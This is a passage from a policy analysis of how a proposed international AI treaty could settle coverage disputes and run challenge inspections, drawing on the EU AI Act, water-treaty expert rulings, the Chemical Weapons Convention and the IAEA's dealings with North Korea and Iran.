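3. The Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below 10²⁵ FLOP. For the latter it considers criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.
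4. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under those criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model meets the conditions. The Commission then decides how to respond. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for access through an API or to the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge a designation in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend it.

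The classification provisions have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to test models and fine their providers only since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to show how well the procedure works, so for now one can judge only its design.

The presumption would be worth copying. A treaty with a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover a weak model that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and miss a highly capable one that used 9 × 10²⁴. Under the European rule, the developer of the first model can try to prove that it is less capable than the leading models, and the Commission can still designate the second model. Above the threshold, the developer has to produce the evidence, and it also has the best access to it. The drawback is that a developer below the threshold can't be sure that its model is exempt.

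The Act's preamble also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's total. This addresses a gap in MIRI's draft over small models that learn from a large model's outputs. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. This is slower than letting a director-general change it, as MIRI proposes, but it gives developers more warning.

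Other parts of the procedure would be hard to transfer to a treaty. The Commission opens the case, gathers the evidence and makes the decision. Companies tolerate this because independent courts can overrule the Commission and because they want access to a large market, but a state would be unlikely to accept a treaty secretariat with all those roles. The Act also excludes models used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it mostly concerns models that a company puts on the market. It would not cover a secret model used by B's army, which is the kind of model A would worry about most.

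### When a narrow ruling helps

The three procedures differ most in how a case starts and in what follows when the answer is yes:

| | Espoo inquiry | Indus neutral expert | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Either state | Either state | The provider, the Commission or an alert from the panel |
| Who decides | Three experts | One engineer | The Commission |
| Time limit | Two months, or four if extended | None fixed | Two weeks to notify, none for the decision |
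| Legal force | Advisory in the text, final as the committee reads it | Binding | Binding, with court review |
| If the rule applies | The state must assess the project and consult its neighbour | The plant must meet the design limits | The provider must test the model and manage its risks |

The losing side in each case finds the result easier to accept because the consequences are tolerable, though Ukraine still resisted. Ukraine could have dug the canal after assessing it and consulting Romania, and India kept its dam. A company whose model poses systemic risk can still sell it.

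Under MIRI's draft, a finding that B's training run exceeded the lower limit would only require B to report the run and admit monitors, but a finding that it exceeded the higher limit would make the run illegal. B would fight the second finding as hard as an accusation of cheating, since it would lose the model either way. Limiting a procedure to whether a rule applies lowers the stakes only if the rule imposes modest duties, so this kind of procedure suits a reporting threshold much better than a threshold for a ban.

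Separating coverage from blame can also discourage disclosure. If an adverse ruling can do no more than require B to declare the model, B has little reason to declare anything until somebody complains. The treaty could limit this leniency to states that had run the agreed evaluation, kept the results and got a score close to the threshold. If B had deleted its logs or given the project a false name, the executive council could still consider blame afterwards.

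A narrow question doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Baglihar took 21 months from the expert's appointment and the Bystroe inquiry took about 18, which is not much faster than the quickest trade panels. River studies need fieldwork, but testing a model that B acknowledges should take days or weeks. The larger danger for an AI treaty is a delay like the one over Kishenganga and Ratle, where the parties spent years disputing who should answer the question.

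### Sorting the questions under a capability threshold

Suppose a treaty covers any model that completes at least 50 per cent of an agreed set of hacking tasks. State B admits that it has the model but says that it scores below that threshold. Whether the model reached 50 per cent is largely a technical question, but some of the choices that determine the score depend on what the parties meant to control.

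| Question | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Is the answer key wrong on a particular task? | Technical experts |
| Did the model reach 50 per cent under the written protocol? | Technical experts |
| May testers train the model further before they test it? | The treaty, or a legal panel if the text is silent |
| Does a model with its software tools count as one model? | The treaty, or a legal panel |
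| Have the tasks leaked into the training data? | Technical experts, but the parties choose the replacement tasks |

Whether the testers may train the model further could easily decide the case. Suppose the model completes 46 per cent of the tasks as B delivers it and 58 per cent after the testers train it for a day on worked examples. The experts may agree on both numbers, but if the protocol doesn't mention further training, they can't say whether the model is covered without deciding what "capability" means in the treaty. Like Lafitte, they would then be making law while appearing to take a measurement.

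If State A expected engineers to favour the most thorough test, it would want them to decide whether further training is allowed. State B would say that the question was legal and that testing had to wait for a legal panel. Each could present its choice as a matter of principle. B would also gain from the argument, because it could keep using the model in the meantime.

A list of technical questions would help, as the Indus treaty's annex did at Baglihar, but it can't cover every new training method. An AI treaty also needs one person or body to assign each question to the experts or the lawyers within a few days, and testing should continue even if a state objects to the assignment. The World Bank lacked this power under the Indus treaty, where it could appoint people but could not decide which of the two proceedings should go first.

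The experts could also give conditional findings. In this example they would report that the model is below the threshold if the treaty excludes further training and above it if the treaty includes it. A legal panel would then choose between the two interpretations, and its choice would apply to later models too. The two groups could work at the same time without giving contradictory rulings, since the experts would only score the model and the panel would only interpret the treaty. The panel would not be needed when both interpretations gave the same result. If the model scored 30 per cent as delivered and 38 per cent after further training, for example, it would be exempt either way, and the dispute over interpretation could wait for a model whose status depended on it.

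## Challenge inspections

A repeat test or an expert ruling helps only if B admits that it has the model. If B denies it, inspectors have to look for it, and a challenge inspection lets them do so at any site, declared or not. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for these inspections, and it gives the inspected state no right to refuse.

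### From the request to the report

Article IX of the convention creates the right to an inspection, and Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable. A sends its request to the executive council and the director-general at the same time. The request must name:

- the state to be inspected and the airport or other point of entry
- the size and type of the site
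- the provisions that B may have broken, and the circumstances
- "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
- the observer whom A wants to send.

A can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspection team travels. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour and starts assembling the team, which cannot include citizens of A or B.

The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, under the three-quarters rule described earlier. Preparations continue while it deliberates, and if too few members turn up to vote, the inspection goes ahead. B must learn the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. If B gets only that minimum notice and then uses all the time the annex allows, the inspection of an undeclared site runs as follows:

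| Hours after B learns the location | Latest point for |
|---|---|
| 12 | The team's arrival at the point of entry |
| 24 | B to start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | B to accept A's perimeter or propose another |
| 48 | The team to reach the perimeter and start watching the exits |
| 120 | The team to get inside |
| 204 | The end of the inspection, unless B agrees to extend it |

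The perimeter is the boundary of the area to be inspected. A draws it at least 10 metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security fence. B can propose a different line, but it must enclose all of A's. If B and the inspection team still disagree after 72 hours at the site, B's line becomes final. A larger perimeter keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait, but it also gives B more places to hide things.

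B has less time before inspectors enter many of the sites it has already declared. The team must reach those sites within 24 hours of landing, and at declared chemical plants it can enter after a briefing of no more than three hours. Inspectors can enter such a plant about 39 hours after B learns the location, compared with 120 hours for an undeclared site, which is the kind A most needs to see.

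Nobody has to record what leaves the site on the first day, and B can keep the records itself on the second. Once the team arrives, it logs and photographs the traffic and can inspect departing lorries, although B may limit how closely it inspects them. The team can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, but it may not search people who leave or their private cars.

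B can refuse A's observer, but the report will record the refusal. If B accepts the observer, the observer may stay in touch with A's embassy and make recommendations, which the team can ignore.

Once inside, the team has 84 hours. It submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. B sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the secretariat not to circulate unrelated secrets. The final report is due within 30 days and must assess how much access B gave. The council then considers whether B broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if A did abuse that right, the council considers whether A should pay some of the cost.

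### Managed access

Managed access means negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. B must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed substances are present, or admit only one inspector to a room. Where it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing relevant. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

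B can also ask the team to inspect a random selection of rooms. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed this using an invented case. The inspectors in the scenario agreed to enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, so if one room held the evidence, they had a one in three chance of choosing it. Several experts thought the team should have walked past all 15 rooms, with the doors open, before picking five. Random selection works better when the rooms are alike, as in a row of storage bunkers.

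The experts also discussed the software that hides part of a chemical analysis to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting it reports only "yes" or "no", so the chemist can't tell whether the match was exact or whether the machine is working. They suggested running the full analysis in front of the host's staff instead. Anyone designing a confidential test of an AI model faces the same choice, because reporting only pass or fail protects the weights but makes a faulty test hard to notice.

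### What trial inspections taught

Britain, the United States, India, Brazil and several other countries have practised challenge inspections on their own sites. British officials concluded that, with careful preparation, they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They advised hosts to admit when they didn't know an answer, because a wrong one damages trust. When hosts were too helpful, inspectors began to feel that the hosts were steering them.

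In one British exercise, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something. During a trial at a chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums, so anyone could have driven documents out in a car. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

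The trials used teams of about ten people. The workshop's scenario, an inspection of a chemical complex of about 700 acres, needed 30. The experts expected a team of that size to have trouble even finding seats on commercial flights. They recommended sending a few people ahead to watch the complex's gates.

These exercises tested hosts who wanted to protect secrets, but not hosts who had broken the treaty and had a lot to lose if caught. They show that inspectors can work inside a secret site without learning everything about it, but they provide much less evidence about how often inspectors would catch a violator.

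### Why no state has asked for one

In 1992, some people expected three or four requests for challenge inspections a year, according to Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist writing in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (edited by Thakur and Haru, 2006). But Bertha (2021) found in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that no state had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, and no request is publicly known since 2021.

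The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention and in 2000 alleged that it held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Iran denied the allegation, but the United States never asked for an inspection. Cuba accused the United States of a violation at Guantánamo Bay but did not ask for one either.

One likely reason is the risk of finding nothing. The workshop's experts thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that held filled munitions, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. Suppose state A is 50 per cent sure that a site is in violation, and inspectors would find evidence at 30 per cent of such sites. If they find nothing, A should still be about 41 per cent sure, but other governments may conclude that the site is compliant.

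Tucker speculated that the United States might have been protecting its intelligence sources in the Iranian case. The reasons for the decision are not public, but his explanation is plausible because a request must include the information behind it. The observer can brief the inspectors in confidence, but only after A has made its case to the council.

Fear of retaliation can deter states from requesting a challenge inspection, and it is hard to address. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* suggests that several states could make a joint request, so that no single one becomes the target, and expects the council to block a frivolous request made in return. But blocking a request takes 31 of 41 votes. This threshold makes it hard for the accused state's allies to block the original request, and it would protect a retaliatory request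 in the same way.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame great-power patrons for the lack of challenge inspections. The chemical treaty's voting rule makes it hard for a patron to stop an inspection, but the patron could help B escape a formal finding afterwards, and A might want the patron's cooperation on something else. States have also had easier options, and several used the clarification procedure to settle their doubts. Iran, China and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust such consultations before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports its position. The negotiators replaced a duty to make every effort to consult with advice to do so "whenever possible".

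The Syrian case illustrates several of these reasons. In April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus. Greengarden argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The three states knew exactly where the buildings were, and he counts 12 council members that would probably have supported the request, one more than they needed to stop the council from blocking it.

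The OPCW was already inspecting the Barzah site in Syria, because in 2016 its council had ordered two visits a year. Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017 and asked for a postponement on security grounds. The team got in on 25 February but did not see every area. The first two visits found no listed chemicals or forbidden activity. A challenge inspection would have given Syria five days' warning instead of five weeks', but it might still have found nothing, and Syria and Russia would have used that result to their advantage.

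There may well have been something to find elsewhere in Syria. Since President Assad's fall in December 2024, the new authorities have cooperated with the OPCW, which restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September they had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). An inspection in 2018 might still have missed those bombs, since A has to name the right site.

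No single explanation fits every case. Secret sources matter more in the Iranian case than in the Syrian one, where victims had posted thousands of videos. In Syria, special missions outside the challenge procedure already provided another way to investigate. Each year without a request also makes the first one a bigger political event, and so harder to make.

### The demand on North Korea in 1993

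The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a related power to demand special inspections itself, so no state has to make a formal accusation.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation two years earlier. IAEA inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which the separation process removes, so inspectors can date a separation by how much americium has built up since. The samples indicated several operations, and the plutonium did not match the waste said to have come from separating it. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it had declared, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much.

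American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that looked like nuclear waste stores, whose contents could have filled in the missing history. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March it gave three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, but the inspectors did not get into the sites.

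Scher and colleagues cite this case to show how an inspectorate can benefit from states' intelligence. The agency's own measurements mattered at least as much, because they revealed a mismatch in samples that North Korea had let it take. Its case therefore did not rest only on photographs from a hostile government. An AI secretariat could look for similar mismatches at declared data centres. If B reported a small training run at a site whose chips had run at full power for three months, the secretariat would have reason, without any help from A, to ask what else the chips had been computing.

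### Article X(3) of the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them faster. A state can request an inspection on the basis of "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The executive council must approve the request, which requires consensus in the November 2025 text. The inspected state then has 24 hours to let the team in. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave it. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids searches of people and private cars.

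The 24 hours start when the council calls for the inspection, and the draft gives the council no deadline for doing so. If B has a seat, it takes part in the discussion and can start removing evidence before the 24 hours begin. The officials also have to reach the site. This would be easier for the United States and China than for a team flying to a third state, because the two countries would already have inspectors on each other's territory to watch declared training runs.

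National law could be another obstacle. According to Tucker, American officials need a criminal warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry, and a separate warrant for each owner. A data centre may have a landlord, a company that owns the chips and another that rents them. B would need to change its laws before it could reliably open such a building to inspectors within a day.

Both sides must approve the inspectors. This keeps out obvious spies, but it would also let B reject the most capable people. The draft requires the technical body to keep lists of approved inspectors, so that the parties can argue over names in advance. It does not specify what happens if B has approved nobody.

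Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council agrees to change the number. The chemical treaty has no such limit. A cap protects B from harassment, but it also means B knows the most searches it can face in a year. If A suspects 60 sites and can't rank them, 20 inspections give it a one in three chance of reaching the right one that year. B could also rent ordinary warehouses and fit them with large cooling units as decoys, so that A uses up its inspections on them.

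The draft doesn't specify how long inspectors may stay or what B may cover up. Inspectors must pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, but whatever they report to the technical body also goes to the United States and China. B would therefore have to protect its secrets at the site, so managed access is more important than the draft's lack of detail suggests.

### What inspectors could find in a data centre

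Physical inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, though they take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of hardware and continuous checks for deception, is not yet feasible.

A team could look for five main kinds of evidence:

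| Evidence | What it could show | What B could do in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many there are, and whether their serial numbers match sales records | Remove a few hundred, but not 20,000 |
| Power records | How hard the site worked, and when | Alter its own readings, and perhaps a state utility's |
| Job and network logs | When a run started and how many chips it used | Delete or forge them |
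| Stored weights | Which models were at the site | Copy them elsewhere and erase them |
| Staff interviews | What the run was for, and which records are missing | Coach people or send them away |

A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. It fits on a wallet-sized drive and could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 11 minutes. Searching people and vehicles would stop anyone from carrying out the drive, but it would not stop B from sending the file over the network, which B could do before the officials arrived. An AI treaty would have to require B to preserve its files and network records from the moment it learned of the request, and inspectors would need a way to check whether it had.

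Chips are much harder to remove. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 20,000 chips in such servers weigh roughly 325 tonnes, not counting cables and cooling. But 320 chips are enough to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold of MIRI's ban in 90 days, and B could take them away in a single lorry, because their servers weigh only about five tonnes. The inspectors would then find empty racks, which are suspicious but do not show what ran on them.

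Power records are useful because they cover the past. A site with 20,000 chips that draws 20 megawatts for 90 days uses about 43,000 megawatt-hours. If B claimed that the chips had run for only 30 days, its electricity bills should show about a third of that. Inspectors couldn't tell from power records whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers with an old one, so they would need the logs as well.

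The British trials suggest that inspectors should deal with forged logs by following an audit trail, comparing records that different people keep for different purposes. In a data centre, these might include electricity bills, orders for replacement chips, staff overtime and invoices from suppliers. Baker and colleagues add suppliers' own documents and security camera footage. B could delete one log in seconds, but would struggle to make all the other records match a false story within a day. Inspectors would most likely find discrepancies that B can't explain, rather than a file labelled with the name of a forbidden model.

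The chemical treaty's managed access rules would prevent much of this work. A factory can cover its screens to protect its secrets while inspectors look for nerve agent, but in a data centre the evidence is on the computers. An AI treaty would instead have to list what B may not withhold, starting with the number of chips, the power readings, the list of jobs and the digital fingerprints of stored weights. B could still hide customers' data and the details of its training methods. The inspectorate would also need experts in forensic computing. The OPCW did not recruit them at the time of Tucker's workshop, and its inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed.

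*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a narrower search, in which inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. If B had tampered with 50 racks out of 1,000, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had tampered with only five, the chance would fall to about 27 per cent. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a large training run but unlikely to find a single storage unit holding a copy of the weights.

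### Finding a site and finding a model

Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips and verifying what they are used for as separate tasks. A challenge inspection is better suited to locating chips, because the requesting state has to name a site and a building with thousands of chips in it can't easily be moved. A model has no fixed location. The inspected state may have trained it at one site, stored it at a second and be running it at a third, perhaps in another country.

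How much an undeclared site proves depends on the treaty. MIRI's draft treaty requires states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, so an undeclared site with 20,000 chips would be a violation even if inspectors never learned what the chips had been used for. Under a treaty with only a capability threshold, the same discovery would prove very little. The accusing state would still need the model to show that it crossed the threshold, and the accused state would have had time to send it away.

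B can also make the site hard to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a large model under the sea, but only with great difficulty, because the chips need so much hands-on maintenance. Hiding the chips in mines would be easier, and disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention. An inspection can confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but intelligence work has to identify the building first.

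Challenge inspections are also harder when a state splits a run between sites. Under the chemical treaty, each request covers the area inside a single perimeter. If B spread 20,000 chips over 40 sites of 500 chips, A would need 40 requests, twice the annual limit in MIRI's draft. The first visit would also warn B's staff at the other 39 sites. Inspecting several sites at once would work better, but it would require a much larger team than any that practised in the chemical trials.

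### Who would inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two parties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many parties use inspectors from an international organization 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-party treaties. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, because hundreds of states can't easily organize inspections of one another and a neutral body's findings are harder for governments to dismiss. The figures only partly support this, because more than half of the many-party cases didn't use inspectors from an international organization.

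The older model, in which each state sends its own inspectors, can work well between two rivals. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. MIRI's November draft does not specify who would employ its challenge inspectors. *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, in the version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes them officials of the treaty agency.

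Staffing a neutral team would be harder for AI than for chemistry. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to the Uppsala researchers, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, and already loses experienced people as a result. If an AI treaty adopted the chemical treaty's rule excluding citizens of the accusing and accused states, a dispute between the United States and China would rule out many of the people who know how the largest training runs work.

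The Uppsala researchers see two further differences. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge what a model can do as well as whether something is present. A computation threshold reduces the need for such judgments, since inspectors only have to establish how many operations B performed. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. An AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its procedures, and B could argue during a visit that the old ones didn't apply to its new hardware.

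Challenge inspections are also vulnerable to shortages of staff and money. Bertha puts the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people, so one team of 30 would take almost a third of them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organization was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its share. A large state that does not want inspections can therefore weaken them by withholding its contributions, even if it never refuses an inspection.

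### Whether an unused right deters

Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer who also wrote for Thakur and Haru's book, argues that the main purpose of the right to request a challenge inspection is deterrence, which it can serve even though no state has used it since 1997. A government that knows inspectors could come to any building at short notice has a reason not to start a forbidden programme. The right also makes cheating harder, because B has to keep the secret site ready to clear within days and the staff ready to lie, which limits how many people it can involve.

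There is little evidence that the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations, because a government that abandons a plan for fear of inspectors is unlikely to announce it. The absence of requests does not show that deterrence has failed, since there would also be few requests if most members were obeying the treaty. The clearest evidence against deterrence is Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later used chlorine as a weapon, the first documented case of a member using chemical weapons. By then, members had gone 16 years without requesting a challenge inspection, so the Syrian government had little reason to expect one.

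A rough calculation shows why B's expectation of a request matters. Suppose B thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that A will request an inspection of B's secret site, and a 50 per cent chance that inspectors will find evidence if they come. B's risk of exposure is then 1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over ten years. If the chance of a request were 20 per cent a year, the ten-year risk would be about 65 per cent. If it stayed at 2 per cent but inspectors always found the evidence, the ten-year risk would be only about 18 per cent.

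An AI treaty could therefore gain more from making inspections ordinary than from making them a few hours faster. The 1987 missile treaty did this at listed sites by giving each side a quota of short-notice inspections, initially 20 a year, that required no accusation. Both countries used them regularly. If an AI treaty allowed each state a few such visits a year to places of its choice, including undeclared ones, A would not have to show secret evidence or stake its reputation on finding something. The quota would have to be small, because A's rivals would get the same right and each visit would expose some commercial secrets.

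## Refusal, deadlock and a dispute worked through

B can refuse to cooperate with any of these procedures. It can send an empty answer, withhold the model from testers or turn inspectors away. The council may also be unable to decide. Unless the treaty sets out what happens next, A will have spent several weeks and learned little.

### What a refusal proves

Refusing a test is evidence against B, and it is stronger evidence when an innocent state would lose little by agreeing. Protecting B's secrets during a test therefore also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose A puts the chance of an undeclared covered model at 17 per cent, as it did after learning of the shell company, and B then refuses a test. If 80 per cent of violators would refuse, but 40 per cent of innocent states would too because they feared for their model's weights, A's estimate rises only to about 30 per cent. If the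 test protected the weights so well that only 5 per cent of innocent states would refuse, the same refusal would raise the estimate to 77 per cent.

The treaty can shift the burden of proof, so that a model counts as covered until B shows otherwise. MIRI's draft contains two weaker rules of this kind. The technical body can reject a declared training run if the state doesn't give it enough access to the data. And if a run breaks the draft's limits without authorization, the parties must assume its aim is superintelligence. The second rule concerns only B's purpose. A would still have to establish that the run took place and how large it was, and B would dispute both.

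A presumption that the model is covered would be more useful in a coverage dispute, but it needs two limits. State A should first have to meet the standard of evidence for a formal complaint. Otherwise, it could gain access to every laboratory in a rival state by accusing them all. The presumption should also impose only modest duties, such as declaring the model and admitting monitors, because some innocent states will refuse to cooperate in order to protect their secrets.

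A treaty can also make cooperation itself a duty. Refusal is then a breach whatever the model can do, and the council doesn't have to guess why B refused. The board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, took this approach with Iran in June 2025.

### The finding against Iran

Under an agreement with the IAEA, Iran must declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. From 2019 the agency asked about man-made uranium particles at places Iran had not declared, and between 2020 and 2024 its board passed five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 the board found, in a resolution published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance.

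The board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a weapon. It also put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025). If the resolution had needed votes from two-thirds of all 35 board members, as the chemical weapons council requires of its own members, it would have fallen five votes short.

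Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 21 June, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Iran's foreign ministry called the allegations at the IAEA a "final pretext" for the war. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, replied that it was "absolutely absurd" to treat a report as approval for an attack, according to Stickings (2025) in *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war*. The order of events does not show that the finding caused the attacks, since UN Geneva's account of the vote already mentioned rumours of an impending Israeli strike.

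The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but the agency lost track of the uranium. Days before the war, Grossi had put Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 400 kilograms. Iranian state media said Iran had moved the stock before the American strikes (Jenča, 2025, *ASG Jenča warns Security Council of dangerous escalation after U.S. strikes*). In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and Iran had not accounted for the stock. Iran argued that the United States, as a board member, would learn whatever inspectors found and could use it to plan further attacks (The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

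### The Security Council and milder penalties

In June 2026 the IAEA's board noted in a resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in twelve months. That September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the decision and both have vetoes.

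The same route had worked better twenty years earlier. After the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. No permanent member vetoed these measures. An AI treaty could rely on the Council against a smaller state that both the United States and China wanted to stop, but not against either of those two countries.

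Other penalties don't need the Security Council. Under MIRI's draft, only parties may own or operate the AI chips and chip factories that require supervision. The organization could suspend B's right to buy chips until B admitted inspectors. This would hurt a state that imports its chips much more than one that makes them.

The other parties could also stop complying themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines devices that would let chip owners prove how they use their chips. It predicts that states would respond to violations partly by ending their own compliance, and says this would make the world more dangerous for everyone. A's threat to do this is hard to believe because A would harm itself as well as B.

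A temporary halt is better suited to an unfinished dispute. MIRI's draft lets the technical body pause a monitored run that shows worrying capabilities, and a state that discovers an illegal run must stop it. Neither rule clearly applies when B says the run is small or doesn't exist. The council can use its own powers only after it has found a violation, and B may have finished the model by then.

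A mistaken halt would cost B fairly little. At 2025 prices, the 20,000 chips at the suspicious site would cost about $625 million. If they last four years, two idle weeks would waste about $6 million of hardware, though B would also lose staff time and ground to competitors. The treaty organization could compensate B if the ruling favored it. Stopping use of the model would hurt B more, because customers may depend on it. But a full shutdown is easier to verify, because outsiders can see the site's power consumption fall. If B stopped one training run and kept serving customers, inspectors would have to confirm it.

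### Protective actions

If everything else fails, states may act alone. Most treaties don't mention this, but Article XII of MIRI's draft sets rules for it. Any party may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the draft, or is about to. Such actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware.

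The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in urgent cases. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents. They argue that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and that written limits may help prevent abuse. They also note that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

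The main objection is that the clause makes a mistaken finding far more costly. Let C be the cost of acting against an innocent state and M the cost of leaving a real violation alone. Acting makes sense when the probability of a violation is higher than

C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that M is $625 million. To justify a two-week halt that costs $6 million, the probability has to exceed about 1 per cent. To justify a strike that destroys $625 million of chips, it has to exceed 50 per cent, and the threshold is higher still if deaths and the risk of war are counted. But the draft's preamble says that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that took this literally would set M so high that very weak evidence could justify a strike.

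The draft's standards of evidence do little to prevent this. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for a strike, standards that barely differ. The presumption about B's aims increases the risk, because a mistake in counting operations could make B appear to have both violated the treaty and had a motive for doing so. The treaty should at least set a separate and much higher standard of proof for the use of force.

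The clause could also make it harder to reach a correct finding. A neutral government might vote to declare B's model covered if B would then have to admit monitors, but abstain if the vote could lead to an air raid. B would also have more reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's fear that inspection data would guide attacks applies even more strongly to MIRI's draft, because the United States and China would receive all the inspection data.

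A strike might not work either. It can stop a training run by destroying the chips, but a finished model is much easier to move than 400 kilograms of uranium.

### States that never joined

A state that has not joined the treaty has no duty to answer A's questions or admit inspectors, and its refusal is weak evidence because it never promised to cooperate. Under MIRI's draft, the dispute procedure covers only complaints by one party about another, so an accused outsider has no formal way to defend itself. Article XII still allows protective actions against it.

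The promise not to retaliate doesn't bind outsiders either. The draft bases the right to strike on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack. Many governments would deny that training a model comes close to one.

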